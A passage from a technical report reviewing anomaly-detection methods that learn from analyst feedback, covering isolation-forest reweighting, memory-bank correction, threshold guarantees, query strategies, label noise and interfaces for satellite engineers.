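A has the highest score, so the analyst sees it first and labels it normal. The weights on its four branches rise from 1 to 2. B's path includes two of those branches, so the total weight of its path is now 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 and its score falls from −6 to −8. C stays at −7, so it now ranks above B and is the next item for review.

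If the analyst had labelled A an anomaly, the weights on its branches would have dropped to 0, B's score would have risen to −4, and the analyst would have seen B next. With either label, B's score moves by the number of branches it shares with A. In a real forest of 100 trees, similar items share many branches, so one label can move a whole cluster up or down the list.

The program keeps a running total for each branch and sets the branch's cost to zero whenever that total is negative. A branch that has collected several anomaly labels therefore needs several normal labels before its cost rises above zero again.

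This procedure is a form of online mirror descent, a standard method for making a series of decisions and learning from each result. With a suitable learning rate, the gap between the program's total loss over T rounds and that of the best fixed set of weights chosen in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee doesn't directly cover how many anomalies the analyst finds. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the program could achieve a low loss without ever putting an anomaly at the top.

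They also tried a log-likelihood loss, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so making one item less probable makes others more probable. This takes more computation because the program has to use the whole data set after each label.

### Results on benchmark data

To test these methods, researchers usually take a data set built for classification and treat one or more of its rare classes as the anomalies. The thyroid data set, for example, has 73 anomalies among 3,251 records. The much larger forest cover data set has 2,747 anomalies, all of one forest type, among 286,048 records. The simulated analyst always labels the top-ranked item correctly, and after each query the researchers count the anomalies found so far.

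In both the 2016 and 2017 papers, Das and colleagues allowed 60 queries on small data sets and 100 on large ones. AAD always found more anomalies than Loda without feedback. With the isolation forest, it never did worse than the forest alone and sometimes found twice as many anomalies. In plots of two data sets, the queries moved away from areas where the simulated analyst had rejected items and towards areas where it had confirmed them.

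Siddiqui and colleagues ran 100 queries on six of the same data sets. In some cases, feedback more than doubled the rate at which anomalies were found. Their method found more anomalies than AAD on three data sets, about as many on two, and did slightly worse on the sixth, Abalone.

A broader test then covered six families of harder data sets, with 120 to 300 versions in each family and anomalies making up 1% of the items. Feedback helped in five families. In the sixth, Abalone, both AAD and the linear loss found fewer anomalies than the isolation forest did without feedback, by an average of less than one anomaly in 100 queries.

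These are fair tests of how much labels help, because both methods start from the same kind of detector and use the same number of reviews. They also show that the gain depends on the data.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested how much each kind of label helps, by letting the program learn only from anomalies or only from normal items. Normal labels alone generally beat no feedback, but sometimes fell well short of using both kinds. Anomaly labels alone sometimes started more slowly, because the program had nothing to learn from until it found its first anomaly, but eventually overtook normal labels. On a set of spam emails, anomaly labels alone did better than both kinds together. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that anomalies often form clusters, so finding one leads to others like it.

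### Finding an attack

A more realistic test used data from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A red team, people playing the part of attackers, attacked three computers over three to five days while ordinary work went on. On each computer, the detector had to find about 50 processes, files and network connections involved in the attacks, among tens or hundreds of thousands.

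The designers knew which kinds of information might matter, but not which would help. They built 20 sets of features and a forest of 100 trees for each, then combined the forests into one of 2,000 trees. Feedback could then shift weight towards the useful sets. The red team later described what it had done, and Siddiqui and colleagues used that description to supply the simulated analyst's labels.

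The last three columns give the average number of items the simulated analyst had to review to reach the first one from the attack.

| Computer | Items | Items in the attack | No feedback | Linear loss | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Host 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 | 8.1 | 32.2 |
| Host 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

On Host 1, someone checking items at random would need about 3,200 reviews on average to reach the first malicious one. The isolation forest without feedback reduced that to about 43, and feedback with the linear loss reduced it further to fewer than 3.

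Every label before the first discovery is "normal", so these improvements came entirely from rejections. On Host 1, fewer than two rejections were enough on average, probably because the top of the original list held many similar, harmless items, and rejecting one pushed down the others, as happened to B in the example.

Finding the rest of the attack was much harder. After 500 queries, the simulated analyst had seen fewer than 15 malicious items on each computer. Siddiqui and colleagues expected this, because many of the files and programs involved in an attack behave normally. In the researchers' view, the detector should give an analyst a starting point for tracing the attack by other means.

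The results are averages over ten runs, but the runs differ only in their random trees. Each computer had only one attack campaign, and three campaigns are too few to show how much feedback would help against attacks in general. The labels were also better than an analyst could expect to produce during an attack, because they came from the attackers' own account of the attacks.

### Why the top item is a good choice

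Showing the analyst the top-ranked item is an obvious way to find anomalies. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) argues that when anomalies are rare, it is also a good way to teach the detector. In most machine learning, the most useful items to label are those the program is unsure about, and the paper argues that for rare anomalies these are largely the items at the top of the list. If only 3% of the data belongs above the cut-off, the top of the list is close to the boundary between anomalies and normal items, so a yes or a no there is useful to the program.

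The argument depends on the starting weights being nearly right. Let p be the chance that an item near the top is an anomaly. The number of reviews n needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one anomaly is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If p is 20%, 14 reviews are enough. If the starting weights are so poor that p is only 1%, it takes 299. In their experiments, detectors that started from random weights wasted many queries finding the first few anomalies, while those that started from equal weights found them sooner.

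Das and colleagues also offer a proof that, in an idealised case with two detectors, updating the weights never increases the number of labels needed. The proof assumes that no update moves the weights further from the best ones. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which rules out the misleading updates one would worry about.

Their tests on yeast proteins include a case where feedback eventually made the search worse. The data contains three classes of anomaly, and each run counted only one of them as interesting. For two of the classes, the search with feedback stayed ahead of the isolation forest without it. For the third, the search with feedback quickly found a tight cluster of anomalies but later fell behind. The remaining anomalies were scattered among normal items, so confirming one did little to help find the others, and rejecting a normal item lowered the scores of any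 anomalies nearby. The same thing would happen in the two-tree example if B were an attack.

### More hits of the same kind

Because a label affects how similar items are ranked, feedback can also lead an analyst to keep finding the same kind of anomaly. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, measured this in accounting, where auditors look for suspicious entries in a company's books. They used a neural network instead of trees. A simulated auditor still reviewed entries from the top of the list, 25 in each of four rounds, and the program retrained the network on the labels between rounds.

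One data set was an artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, including 850 anomalies of eight kinds. The first 100 entries on the list contained 40 anomalies on average without feedback, while the auditor found 68.3 with feedback. But the average number of different kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, and one kind made up between 79% and 91% of the anomalies found in each run. Four of the eight kinds never appeared among the reviewed entries.

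A control experiment tested whether the extra anomalies came from the labels or from retraining alone. Retraining without the labels found an average of 40.3 anomalies, almost the same as with no feedback, and 3.3 kinds of anomaly. So on average, the labels accounted for the extra anomalies but didn't increase their variety. The experiment had only three runs, though, and the control found between 25 and 61 anomalies.

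Gronewald and colleagues also planted anomalies in the real ledgers of four companies. With feedback, the starting detector found between 17 and 49 more anomalies per 100 reviews. But on two of the four ledgers, a different detector with no feedback did even better, finding 40 anomalies against 29 on one and 98 against 76 on the other. Choosing a better detector can therefore help more than adding feedback to a worse one, although an auditor without labels would have no way to know which detector was better. A high count is also not always what an auditor wants, since nearly all of the 98 anomalies were of a single kind.

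One remedy is to show the analyst several dissimilar items at once. Das, Islam and colleagues take the ten highest-scoring items, find a small set of boxes that covers them all, and pick three items whose boxes overlap as little as possible. On most data sets, the analyst saw a wider range of classes this way than with the top three items. On the data sets plotted in the paper, the search found about as many anomalies as when it always showed the single top item. But the method chooses only from the top ten, so it wouldn't help with a kind of anomaly that the detector ranks thousands of places down.

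### Keeping up with a data stream

So far, the detector has had all the data from the start. In a bank or a computer network, new data keeps arriving and normal behaviour changes. An old tree may then describe conditions that no longer hold, but replacing it discards the weights learned from the analyst's labels.

Das and colleagues replace only the trees that have gone out of date. Their program reads the stream in blocks of, for example, 4,096 items. For each tree, it compares how the new items spread across the final boxes with how earlier items did. It first measures how much this spread varies by chance by repeatedly splitting a single block in half at random. If the spread changes more than chance would explain in enough trees (at least 10 out of 100 at the usual setting), the program replaces those trees with new ones built from the latest block. The simulated analyst labels 20 items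 from each block, and the program keeps the highest-scoring unlabelled items for later.

They tested the method on three data sets where conditions change over time. The last two columns show the share of all anomalies the simulated analyst had seen by the end.

| Data | Labels | Isolation forest, no feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 3,000 | 41% | 80% |
| Electricity prices | 1,500 | 29% | 35% |
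| Weather | 1,000 | 14% | 28% |

On the forest data, about 985 of the first 1,000 items the simulated analyst reviewed with feedback were anomalies, compared with about 490 without it. On the weather data, feedback doubled the number of anomalies found, but more than four out of five items reviewed were still normal.

These budgets are far larger than the 100 or so queries in the earlier tests. After the first 500 labels on the forest data, the detector with feedback had found 18% of the anomalies and the plain isolation forest 12%, so most of the advantage from feedback came later.

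Replacing trees only when the data changes didn't always give the best result. On the electricity data, this adaptive method found 35% of the anomalies, while replacing 80% of the trees with every block found 39%. But the 80% setting did worst on the other two data sets. The adaptive method did reasonably well on all three, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how fast a stream will change.

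### Newer methods

Other methods change the trees themselves. *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026) describes PineForest, which grows extra random trees after the analyst labels an item, then discards some of those that fit the labels worst. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues developed it for astronomy and distribute it in a software library alongside AAD. None of the newer methods is clearly best. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) tested PineForest, Astronomaly and Protege on the same features. Protege found the most anomalies in one data set, while PineForest was the fastest to find the chosen kind of anomaly in the other.

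Many feedback methods also become too slow to use interactively when the data has hundreds of features. Dinkins, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Interactive User Feedback through Precision Matrix Adjustments for High-Dimensional Anomaly Detection*, cite software design research which found that a delay of more than one second interrupts a user's train of thought and a delay of more than ten seconds loses their attention. Their method takes about 0.2 seconds per label, while a deep-learning method they adapted to take one label at a time needed 17 to 26 seconds.

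Their method scores an item by its distance from the average of the data, allowing for how widely the data normally varies in each direction. If u is the difference between the item and the average, the score is

score(x) = uᵀAu

where A is a matrix that says how much a difference in each direction counts. An anomaly label makes differences in that item's direction count for more, and a normal label makes them count for less.

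Suppose the data has two unrelated features, each with a variance of 1. The score is then u₁² + u₂², so an item at (2, 0) scores 4 and one at (0, 2.5) scores 6.25. The analyst then confirms an anomaly at (3, 0). In the simplest form of the update, the score becomes 2u₁² + u₂². The first item lies in the same direction as the confirmed anomaly, so its score rises to 8 and overtakes the second item's, which stays at 6.25. The full method also adjusts how much each feature contributes to the change.

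Dinkins and colleagues gave each method 50 correct labels, then flagged the top 5% of the whole data set and calculated F1. In 20 tests, one class of image served as normal and the anomalies came from other classes. One of the two versions of their method scored highest every time. AAD with an isolation forest beat the mirror descent method in all 20, although mirror descent had done slightly better in the earlier comparison. That comparison counted the anomalies that the analyst saw during the search, while this one measured how well the finished detector sorted the whole data set.

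The new method was less dominant in 13 other tests, where one of its two versions came first in eight. The basic version, which measures distance from a single average, had an F1 of only 0.003 at finding pictures of ankle boots among other clothing, with or without feedback. The other version, which uses several averages, reached 0.251, and AAD with an isolation forest reached 0.559. Measuring distance from the average works badly when the anomalies lie close to it, because they start far down the list and the analyst may never reach one to label.

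In another test, the anomalies were Japanese characters among handwritten digits. The simple distance score had an F1 of 0.740 before any feedback and 0.137 after 50 correct labels. Dinkins and colleagues suggest that the normal data formed several separate clusters, which a single average represents poorly. The version with several averages reached 0.560, but none of the feedback methods matched the 0.740 achieved without feedback.

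## Simulated analysts: other corrections and what simulation leaves out

The methods in the last section use labels to change how much weight a detector gives to each part of its score. Labels can also change the detector's stored examples of normal data, or the threshold above which it flags an item. Most tests of these corrections also rely on simulated analysts, so they assume the analyst answers every question and is never wrong. A few researchers have measured the effect of wrong answers.

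### Editing a detector's memory

In a factory, quality engineers usually can't retrain a detector when they see it make mistakes, and those mistakes rarely reach the people who can. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari propose a correction that the engineers can make themselves. It works on PatchCore, a detector Roth and colleagues introduced in 2022. PatchCore compares small patches of a picture with a memory bank, a store of patches from pictures of good products.

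A neural network divides each picture into a grid of 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. The bank keeps about 1% of the patches from the training pictures, chosen to cover as much of their variety as possible. To score a new picture x, the program takes each patch p and finds the nine most similar patches in the bank. If d(p) is the average distance from p to those nine, then

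score(x) = the largest d(p) among the 784 patches of x

The score depends on the single strangest patch, so one small scratch can be enough to flag a part that is otherwise perfect.

If the engineer marks a flagged picture as normal, the program adds the picture's patches to the bank. Similar patches in later pictures then have close matches and get lower scores. But many of the added patches may duplicate what the bank already holds, and Abbas and colleagues found that this could make the detector worse. They therefore added a filter, called a novelty gate, that admits a patch only if its distance to the nearest patch in the bank is above a fixed limit. The limit is the median of that distance for patches from normal pictures.

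Suppose each patch is a single number, only the nearest match counts, and the bank holds 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The threshold is 0.4 and the gate's limit is 0.2. A normal picture with patches at 1.1, 1.3 and 2.0 scores 0.6, the distance from 2.0 to 1.4, so the detector flags it. The engineer marks it as normal, and the gate admits only the patch at 2.0 to the bank. A later picture with a patch at 2.1 then scores 0.1 instead of 0.7 and passes. A defect at 3.0 scores 1.0 instead of 1.6, still well above the threshold. But a defect at 2.3 scores 0.3 instead of 0.9, so the detector misses it.

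### Starting from ten pictures

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD, a standard set of 5,354 pictures of 15 kinds of object and surface. They split the test pictures into a pool for the simulated engineer to review and a held-out set that received no corrections, and repeated this with 20 splits. To imitate a new production line, they built the first bank from only ten good pictures, which gave it 78 patches.

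After up to 90 reviews, AUROC on the held-out pictures had risen significantly for 12 of the 15 kinds and fallen significantly for none. For 11 kinds, the bank built from ten pictures had started well behind one built from the full training set, and corrections closed a median of 66% of that gap. The table gives six examples.

| Product | Ten pictures | Ten pictures, corrected | Full training set, uncorrected | Reviews |
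|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 12 |
| Transistor | 0.656 | 0.857 | 0.962 | 32 |
| Pill | 0.579 | 0.791 | 0.928 | 77 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |
| Grid | 0.681 | 0.719 | 0.866 | 37 |

The paper's summary says that ten samples plus corrections outperform hundreds of samples without them. That was true of only four kinds, and the margin was more than trivial only for metal nuts and toothbrushes. (The full training set for toothbrushes has just 60 pictures.)

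Corrections helped less when the bank was already built from the full training set. Results improved for the same four kinds of picture with or without the novelty gate. Results for the other six stayed level or got worse without the gate, while with it only the grid pictures got significantly worse.

The simulated engineer also reported missed defects. For each one, the program removed five patches from the bank so that similar defects would have fewer close matches, but this had almost no effect. On toothbrushes, with the full training set, correcting false positives alone raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.972, and correcting missed defects as well added nothing. Correcting only missed defects gave 0.814. One reason is that the program often removed patches that had not determined the score. When Abbas and colleagues made it remove the patches that had, AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, because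 normal pictures depended on the same patches. Storing confirmed defects in a second bank also lowered AUROC, by 0.226 on pills and 0.299 on screws.

An engineer who tested the detector only on the reviewed pictures would have missed these problems, because a picture matches itself once its patches are in the bank. AUROC on the reviewed toothbrush pictures reached 1.000 in every split. AUROC on reviewed pictures rose even for the kinds where corrections made the detector worse on new pictures.

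Rathinavel, Muralidhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Irregular Network Activity with Adversarial Learning and Expert Feedback*, made a similar check on a detector for radio networks. They retrained it on labels for the 5% of items with the least certain predictions. F1 for anomalies rose from 0.90 to 0.94 on one data set and from 0.94 to 0.98 on another, and the gain remained when they left the labelled items out of the test. They call the labels expert feedback but describe no human experts.

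The review counts in the PatchCore study are probably too low for a real factory. The program picks each picture to review from those the detector got wrong, which it can do only because it has the correct labels. An engineer working through alerts would also have to review correctly flagged defects. This weakens the paper's claim that its method needs only 43% as many labels as reviewing every picture. The program also uses the correct labels to set the threshold and the gate's limit.

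Retraining can have a similar effect on detectors that have no memory bank. *Reducing uninteresting anomalies* (Van de Werken, 2025) gives the example of a detector that looks for cancerous liver cells but keeps flagging stray blood cells. The user labels about 50 of the unwanted items. The program then generates similar artificial ones, adds both sets to the normal data and retrains the detector. In tests on cybersecurity and medical data, this could stop about 90% of the unwanted alerts, but only if the unwanted items looked clearly different from the anomalies of interest.

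### Moving the threshold with a guarantee

A simpler correction changes only the threshold, not the scores. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed one for systems that handle ordinary items automatically and send unfamiliar ones to a person, such as a program that diagnoses brain scans and passes unfamiliar scans to a doctor. Their "false positive" is an anomaly that the system accepts as ordinary, which is a false negative in this report's terms. Their method therefore guarantees a limit on the share of anomalies that the detector fails to flag, for instance 5%.

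Designers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary items pass. With that threshold, 60% to 96% of the anomalies on one benchmark also passed. Designers can't simply pick a better threshold in advance, because they don't know what the anomalies will look like.

Vishwakarma and colleagues start with a threshold so low that the analyst sees everything. As labels accumulate, the program estimates what share of anomalies each threshold would miss and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the threshold that flags the fewest items while keeping the estimate plus the margin under the limit.

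When some items pass without review, the program also has to estimate how many anomalies are among them. It sends each unflagged item to the analyst with a small probability p and counts each anomaly found this way 1/p times, so if p is 10%, each one counts as ten. An analyst who has confirmed 190 flagged anomalies and found one more in the random checks would estimate that the detector misses roughly 10 in 200 anomalies, or 5%.

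With high probability, the share of missed anomalies then stays under the limit at all times after an initial period. The proof assumes that the items are independent of each other and that neither the ordinary items nor the anomalies change over time. In simulations, the method kept the share at or below 5%.

The initial period, when the analyst must review every item, can be very long. With a 5% limit, 95% confidence and 1,000 possible thresholds, the published formula gives a safety margin above 5% until the analyst has labelled about 18,000 anomalies. That would take about 90,000 items in one of the simulations, where a fifth of all items were anomalies, and 180 million in a security log where one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack. Halving the limit makes the period about four times as long. The guarantee is therefore of little use for very rare anomalies, but it could suit a clinic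 that sees many unfamiliar scans.

An older method asks about items near the threshold more often than about others. In *Sequential anomaly detection in the presence of noise and limited feedback* (2009), the chance of a request is

1 / (1 + distance between the score and the threshold)

An item exactly at the threshold always goes to the analyst, one at a distance of 1 goes half the time, and one at a distance of 9 goes one time in ten. If the analyst's label contradicts the detector, the threshold moves by a fixed step. The analyst sees items on both sides of the threshold, so it can move either way. But the formula is sensitive to the scale of the scores. In a test on Enron emails, the estimated probabilities were so small that, used directly as scores, they would all have been almost exactly at the threshold, and nearly every email would have gone to the analyst.

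### Which items to ask about

Active Anomaly Discovery always asks about the item at the top of the list, but there are other query strategies. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, compared four of them on simulated recordings from a car's powertrain:

- Random: any recording.
- Top-ranked: the recordings with the highest anomaly scores.
- Uncertain: the recordings that score closest to the current threshold.
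- Diverse: recordings whose scores rise and fall in a different pattern from those already labelled.

The detector scored each moment of a recording, and the labels were used only to choose the threshold. The simulated analyst labelled 1, 5 or 10 recordings in each of five rounds over four weeks. The table shows the final F1.

| Query strategy | 1 label per round | 5 labels per round | 10 labels per round |
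|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Top-ranked | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Diverse | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Without labels, F1 was 0.04, compared with 0.68 for the best possible threshold. The unlabelled method set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of past recordings. As the sample grew, it included more anomalies, which pushed the threshold far too high.

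With few labels, the diverse strategy was clearly the best. It is hard to set a threshold from a handful of similar recordings, so it helps to choose varied ones. With ten labels per round, the random strategy did best, and the diverse one did worse than it had with five. But the results varied so much between runs that small differences in the table mean little. The uncertain strategy did poorly throughout, perhaps because its starting threshold was the average score, so the first recordings it chose as "uncertain" were probably quite ordinary.

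In *Detecting the Undetectable*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) queried the highest-scoring stretches of a signal, plus a random few from each part of the score range to find anomalies with low scores. They then retrained the detector to reconstruct normal stretches well and anomalous ones badly. They tried seven detectors on four data sets, and feedback improved the result in 82% of the 28 combinations. With one of the detectors, they also replaced the chosen queries with random ones, which reduced or almost removed the gain on most of the data.

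The average improvement was 12.39 points on a measure that combines F1 scores under stricter and looser rules for what counts as finding an anomaly. About two thirds of that came from a single detector, which without feedback had scored below 0.08 on every data set. The other six improved by about 5 points on average. Han and colleagues also set the threshold and several settings, including the number of queries, to the values that gave the best F1. An analyst couldn't do that without already having the labels.

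Feedback helped little on one data set, where 31% of the unlabelled stretches were anomalous. Han and colleagues attribute this to the abundance of anomalies, which a few queries could not represent. The detector's ranking may also have contributed, since only 9% of the stretches it selected for queries were anomalous, a lower rate than random selection would have given.

Abbas and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between random and uncertain queries for any of their 15 kinds of product. They offer two reasons. First, adding patches to the bank changes the scores of all pictures, so a correction near the threshold has no special value. Second, most sessions continued until no errors remained, so both strategies eventually corrected the same pictures. The choice could still affect speed. On metal nuts, the uncertain strategy reached its best result after 4 reviews and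 the random one after 9.

In their earlier analysis, which used a single split of the data, random queries did better for 9 of 11 kinds. They retracted that result after the other splits contradicted it. On toothbrushes, the change in AUROC after corrections ranged from −0.03 to +0.31 depending on the split, so one split can easily make either strategy look better.

The random strategy in this study chose only among pictures that the detector had got wrong. Choosing at random from the whole pool worked much worse. With about 13 labels, it raised AUROC on toothbrushes to 0.901, compared with 0.972 for the same number of corrected errors. So the study doesn't show that an engineer can review any pictures and get the same result.

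No query strategy performed best in every comparison, and most of these tests leave out a practical advantage of querying the top-ranked items. Labeling those items is already part of the analyst's search for anomalies, while labeling random or borderline items is mostly extra work to improve the detector.

### Labels only on flagged items

In daily use, analysts usually label only the alerts they receive. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* sets this out as a mathematical problem. The aim is to minimise

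(cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false positive × number of false positives)

but the detector can count only the false positives.

Suppose a detector flags every item that scores 5 or more, and the analyst rejects everything between 5 and 6. The obvious correction is to raise the threshold to 6. If there are also anomalies that score 4, the analyst never sees them, so no label gives a reason to lower the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues' random checks would solve this, but when misses are rare, as in the earlier example with a million events, the analyst would have to check many items to find one.

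Most of the simulations avoid the problem because the simulated analyst can label any item. Correia and colleagues' four strategies all choose from the full set of recordings, and the simulated engineer in the PatchCore study reports missed defects that a real one would never see. That method would lose little without those reports, since all its gain on toothbrushes came from correcting false positives.

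### Wrong labels

Wrong labels do more harm when anomalies are rare, for the same reason that most alerts are then false. If an analyst labels 100 items, 4 of which are anomalies, and gets 10% of the labels wrong, the analyst will on average assign 3.6 correct "anomaly" labels and 9.6 incorrect ones. If half the items are anomalies, the averages are 45 correct and 5 incorrect. A strategy that shows the analyst more anomalies should therefore produce more reliable "anomaly" labels.

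Correia and colleagues tested this by flipping some labels at random. The table shows F1 after four weeks with ten labels per round.

| Share of labels wrong | Random | Top-ranked | Uncertain | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The random strategy's F1 fell by about a tenth when 10% of the labels were wrong and by about two thirds when 30% were. The top-ranked strategy's F1 hardly changed. The other two strategies did better with some wrong labels than with none, which is probably mostly chance. Correia and colleagues point out that errors can cancel out if they fall equally on both sides of the threshold. The diverse strategy was less robust a week earlier, when its F1 fell from 0.50 with correct labels to 0.33 with 30% wrong.

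Every figure in the table is far above the 0.04 that the detector scored without labels, so even poor labels were better than none. But 0.04 is a very low starting point, and the labels were used to set only one number. The simulated errors were also spread evenly across items, while people are more likely to make mistakes on difficult ones.

Such mistakes could undermine Vishwakarma and colleagues' guarantee. The unflagged anomalies are the ones the detector scores as most normal, and they may look normal to the analyst too. If the analyst labels them as normal in the random checks, they aren't counted and the estimate comes out too low. *ASAT* (2025), a follow-up that adjusts the scores as well as the threshold, also assumes correct labels and leaves wrong ones to future work.

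A single wrong label could ruin a small memory bank. If an engineer passes a flagged part that is defective, the program adds up to 784 of the part's patches to the bank. That is about 7% of a bank at the 12,000-patch maximum, but ten times the size of the 78-patch bank that gave the best results. Similar defects would then find close matches and pass. The novelty gate wouldn't prevent this, because it admits the patches that look unfamiliar. An engineer who reviews 20 correctly flagged defects, with a 5% chance of passing each by mistake, has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The simulated engineer couldn't make this mistake, because it was shown only the detector's errors. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the danger and call for a trial with real engineers before anyone uses the method on such small banks.

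One defence is to look for suspicious labels before learning from them. *RAD* (2019) describes a system that learns from a stream of unreliable labels and asks an expert when its two models disagree about an item. Limiting the expert to 20% of the data made the results only slightly worse, because most of the items the system sent for checking had wrong labels. *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data* (2021), by Zhao, Birke and colleagues, extends this system. With 40% of labels wrong, the extended version reached an accuracy of up to 98.95% on attacks against internet-connected devices and 85.03% on failures of cloud computing tasks, which they report as gains of 7% and 14%. But the expert in these tests was again a program with the correct answers, so the tests don't show what would happen if the expert also made mistakes.

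People's confidence in their labels may not be a good guide to the labels' quality. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), ten people labelled anomalies in redacted emails. Nine reported above-average confidence in their ability to label well, and eight said they improved as they went along. If they did improve, their first labels were their worst, and in many feedback systems the first labels influence which items the analyst sees next.

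Labels can also conflict without anyone making a mistake. Andreas Müller's *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a company that monitors thousands of refrigerators. The team that has to save the food can ignore a brief, physically impossible spike in temperature, but the maintenance team treats it as a sign that a sensor needs replacing. A detector that learns from both teams would get opposite labels for the same event. Field studies have also measured disagreement between analysts on the same team.

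### Changing conditions

A label may become wrong when the product, the network or the attackers change. Vishwakarma and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if new kinds of anomaly appear. They suggest estimating the threshold from recent labels only, which shortens the period when the detector misses too many anomalies but doesn't prevent it. *ASAT* suggests detecting the change and starting again, but the analyst would then probably have to review everything for another long period.

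Memory-bank correction adapts easily when good parts start to look different, for example because a factory changes its lighting. The engineer can clear the false positives, adding the new appearance to the bank. But if something that used to be acceptable becomes a fault, its patches are still in the bank, and the only way to remove them deliberately is the correction for missed defects, which didn't work. The study tested neither case, because the MVTec pictures don't change over time.

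### Questions an analyst can't answer

Simulated analysts have an answer for every item, but people may not understand the question. *Validating One-Class Active Learning with User Studies* (Trittenbach, Englhardt and Böhm, 2019) identifies two assumptions behind most simulations. The first is that people label equally well whatever the item and however the program presents it. The second is that people will keep labelling without seeing what difference their labels make.

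They give the example of a program that shows someone 20 numbers, produced by a mathematical transformation of the original data, and asks whether they represent an outlier. Few people could tell, and even those who could would be unable to see how their answer changed a boundary in 20 dimensions, so they might well lose interest.

Trittenbach and colleagues ran into both problems in preliminary work with experts on electricity data from a factory. The experts asked for charts and explanations that went far beyond the detector's results, and preferred the original measurements to the processed features, even when the features were easy to interpret. This is evidence that the problems occur, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the paper doesn't report how many experts there were or how accurate the experts' labels were.

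Forcing engineers to choose between "normal" and "anomaly" turns this uncertainty into wrong labels. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the engineer skip a difficult picture without changing the memory bank. That would keep wrong labels out of the bank, but the detector would learn nothing from the pictures that people find hardest. The method also can't correct the detector on some defects that the engineer recognises at once. If two wires in a cable have swapped places, for example, each patch looks normal and only the arrangement is wrong.

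Trittenbach and colleagues propose testing with people in stages. Researchers would start with a task that almost anyone can judge, such as spotting unusual handwritten digits, and check the labels against known answers. They would then find out which displays and explanations help people label accurately. Next, they would compare detectors and query strategies, and then move on to larger and less familiar data.

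## Case studies of interactive systems for exploring and labelling anomalies

Before judging a flagged item, analysts look at the data around it, compare it with other data and consult colleagues, and sometimes they conclude that they can't tell whether it is an anomaly. Researchers who build interfaces for this work usually evaluate them with case studies, in which a few professionals try the system and give their opinion.

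*MTV* (Liu, Alnegheimish et al., 2021) presents an interface for satellite engineers that also serves as the front end of Sintel. *PIXAL* (Montambault, Brumar et al., 2022) helps business analysts explain groups of anomalies, and *TimberSleuth* (Datta, Self et al., 2022) is for finding illegal timber among import records. ALARM, the fraud system, and the system for monitoring a loom also let analysts make corrections. The systems differ most in what the analyst can change and whether the change reaches the detector.

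| System | What the analyst can change | How the change reaches the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MTV and Sintel | Flagged intervals, tags and comments | Some tags go into weekly retraining |
| PIXAL | Conditions that describe a group of anomalies | It doesn't |
| ALARM | Detection rules | New rules run alongside the detector, which stays the same |
| TimberSleuth | Labels on shipments and on suspicious pairs of details | A second model re-ranks the detector's output |
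| Loom system | Detector weights and rules | Weights change the combined score, and rules make predictions of their own |

### A session with satellite data

Liu and colleagues worked with engineers who run communication satellites. Each satellite sends about 37,000 signals, such as temperatures and voltages. The engineers set alarm thresholds by hand, which took so much work that they watched only a few hundred of them. They got about 20 alarms a day, most of them false, and checked them with spreadsheets and MATLAB.

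MTV's detector predicts what each signal should look like and flags intervals where the prediction error is above a threshold. It ranks the intervals by severity:

severity = (largest error in the interval − threshold) / (mean error + standard deviation of the errors)

If errors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 3, an interval where the error peaks at 4.5 has a severity of 1.

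An engineer first chooses signals and a time scale, for example all the temperature signals in one-hour steps. The program stacks their charts on a shared timeline and colours the flagged intervals. It places signals next to each other if their flagged intervals overlap, because several signals changing together may point to a larger event. The engineer then opens one signal to see the actual and predicted lines, with a band above them that gets thicker as the error grows. Circular charts of each day, month and year help show whether the same behaviour occurs regularly.

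In one of the case studies, it took three engineers to settle a label that a simulated analyst would have supplied instantly. The first tagged a flagged interval in a temperature signal as "investigate", searched for similar shapes, compared them and suspected a gap in the data. The second checked two related signals, found nothing wrong, and switched from six-hour to six-minute steps. At that scale the line was flat, because the program had filled a gap by repeating the last value. The third engineer agreed and changed the tag to "normal".

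The shape search slides a window along the signal and measures how much each stretch differs from the chosen one. It returns up to 100 matches by default, none of which overlap. Engineers can give them all the same tag at once, which makes labelling faster but also repeats any mistake across the matches. They can also mark an interval that the detector missed, adjust the boundaries of a flagged one, or delete it.

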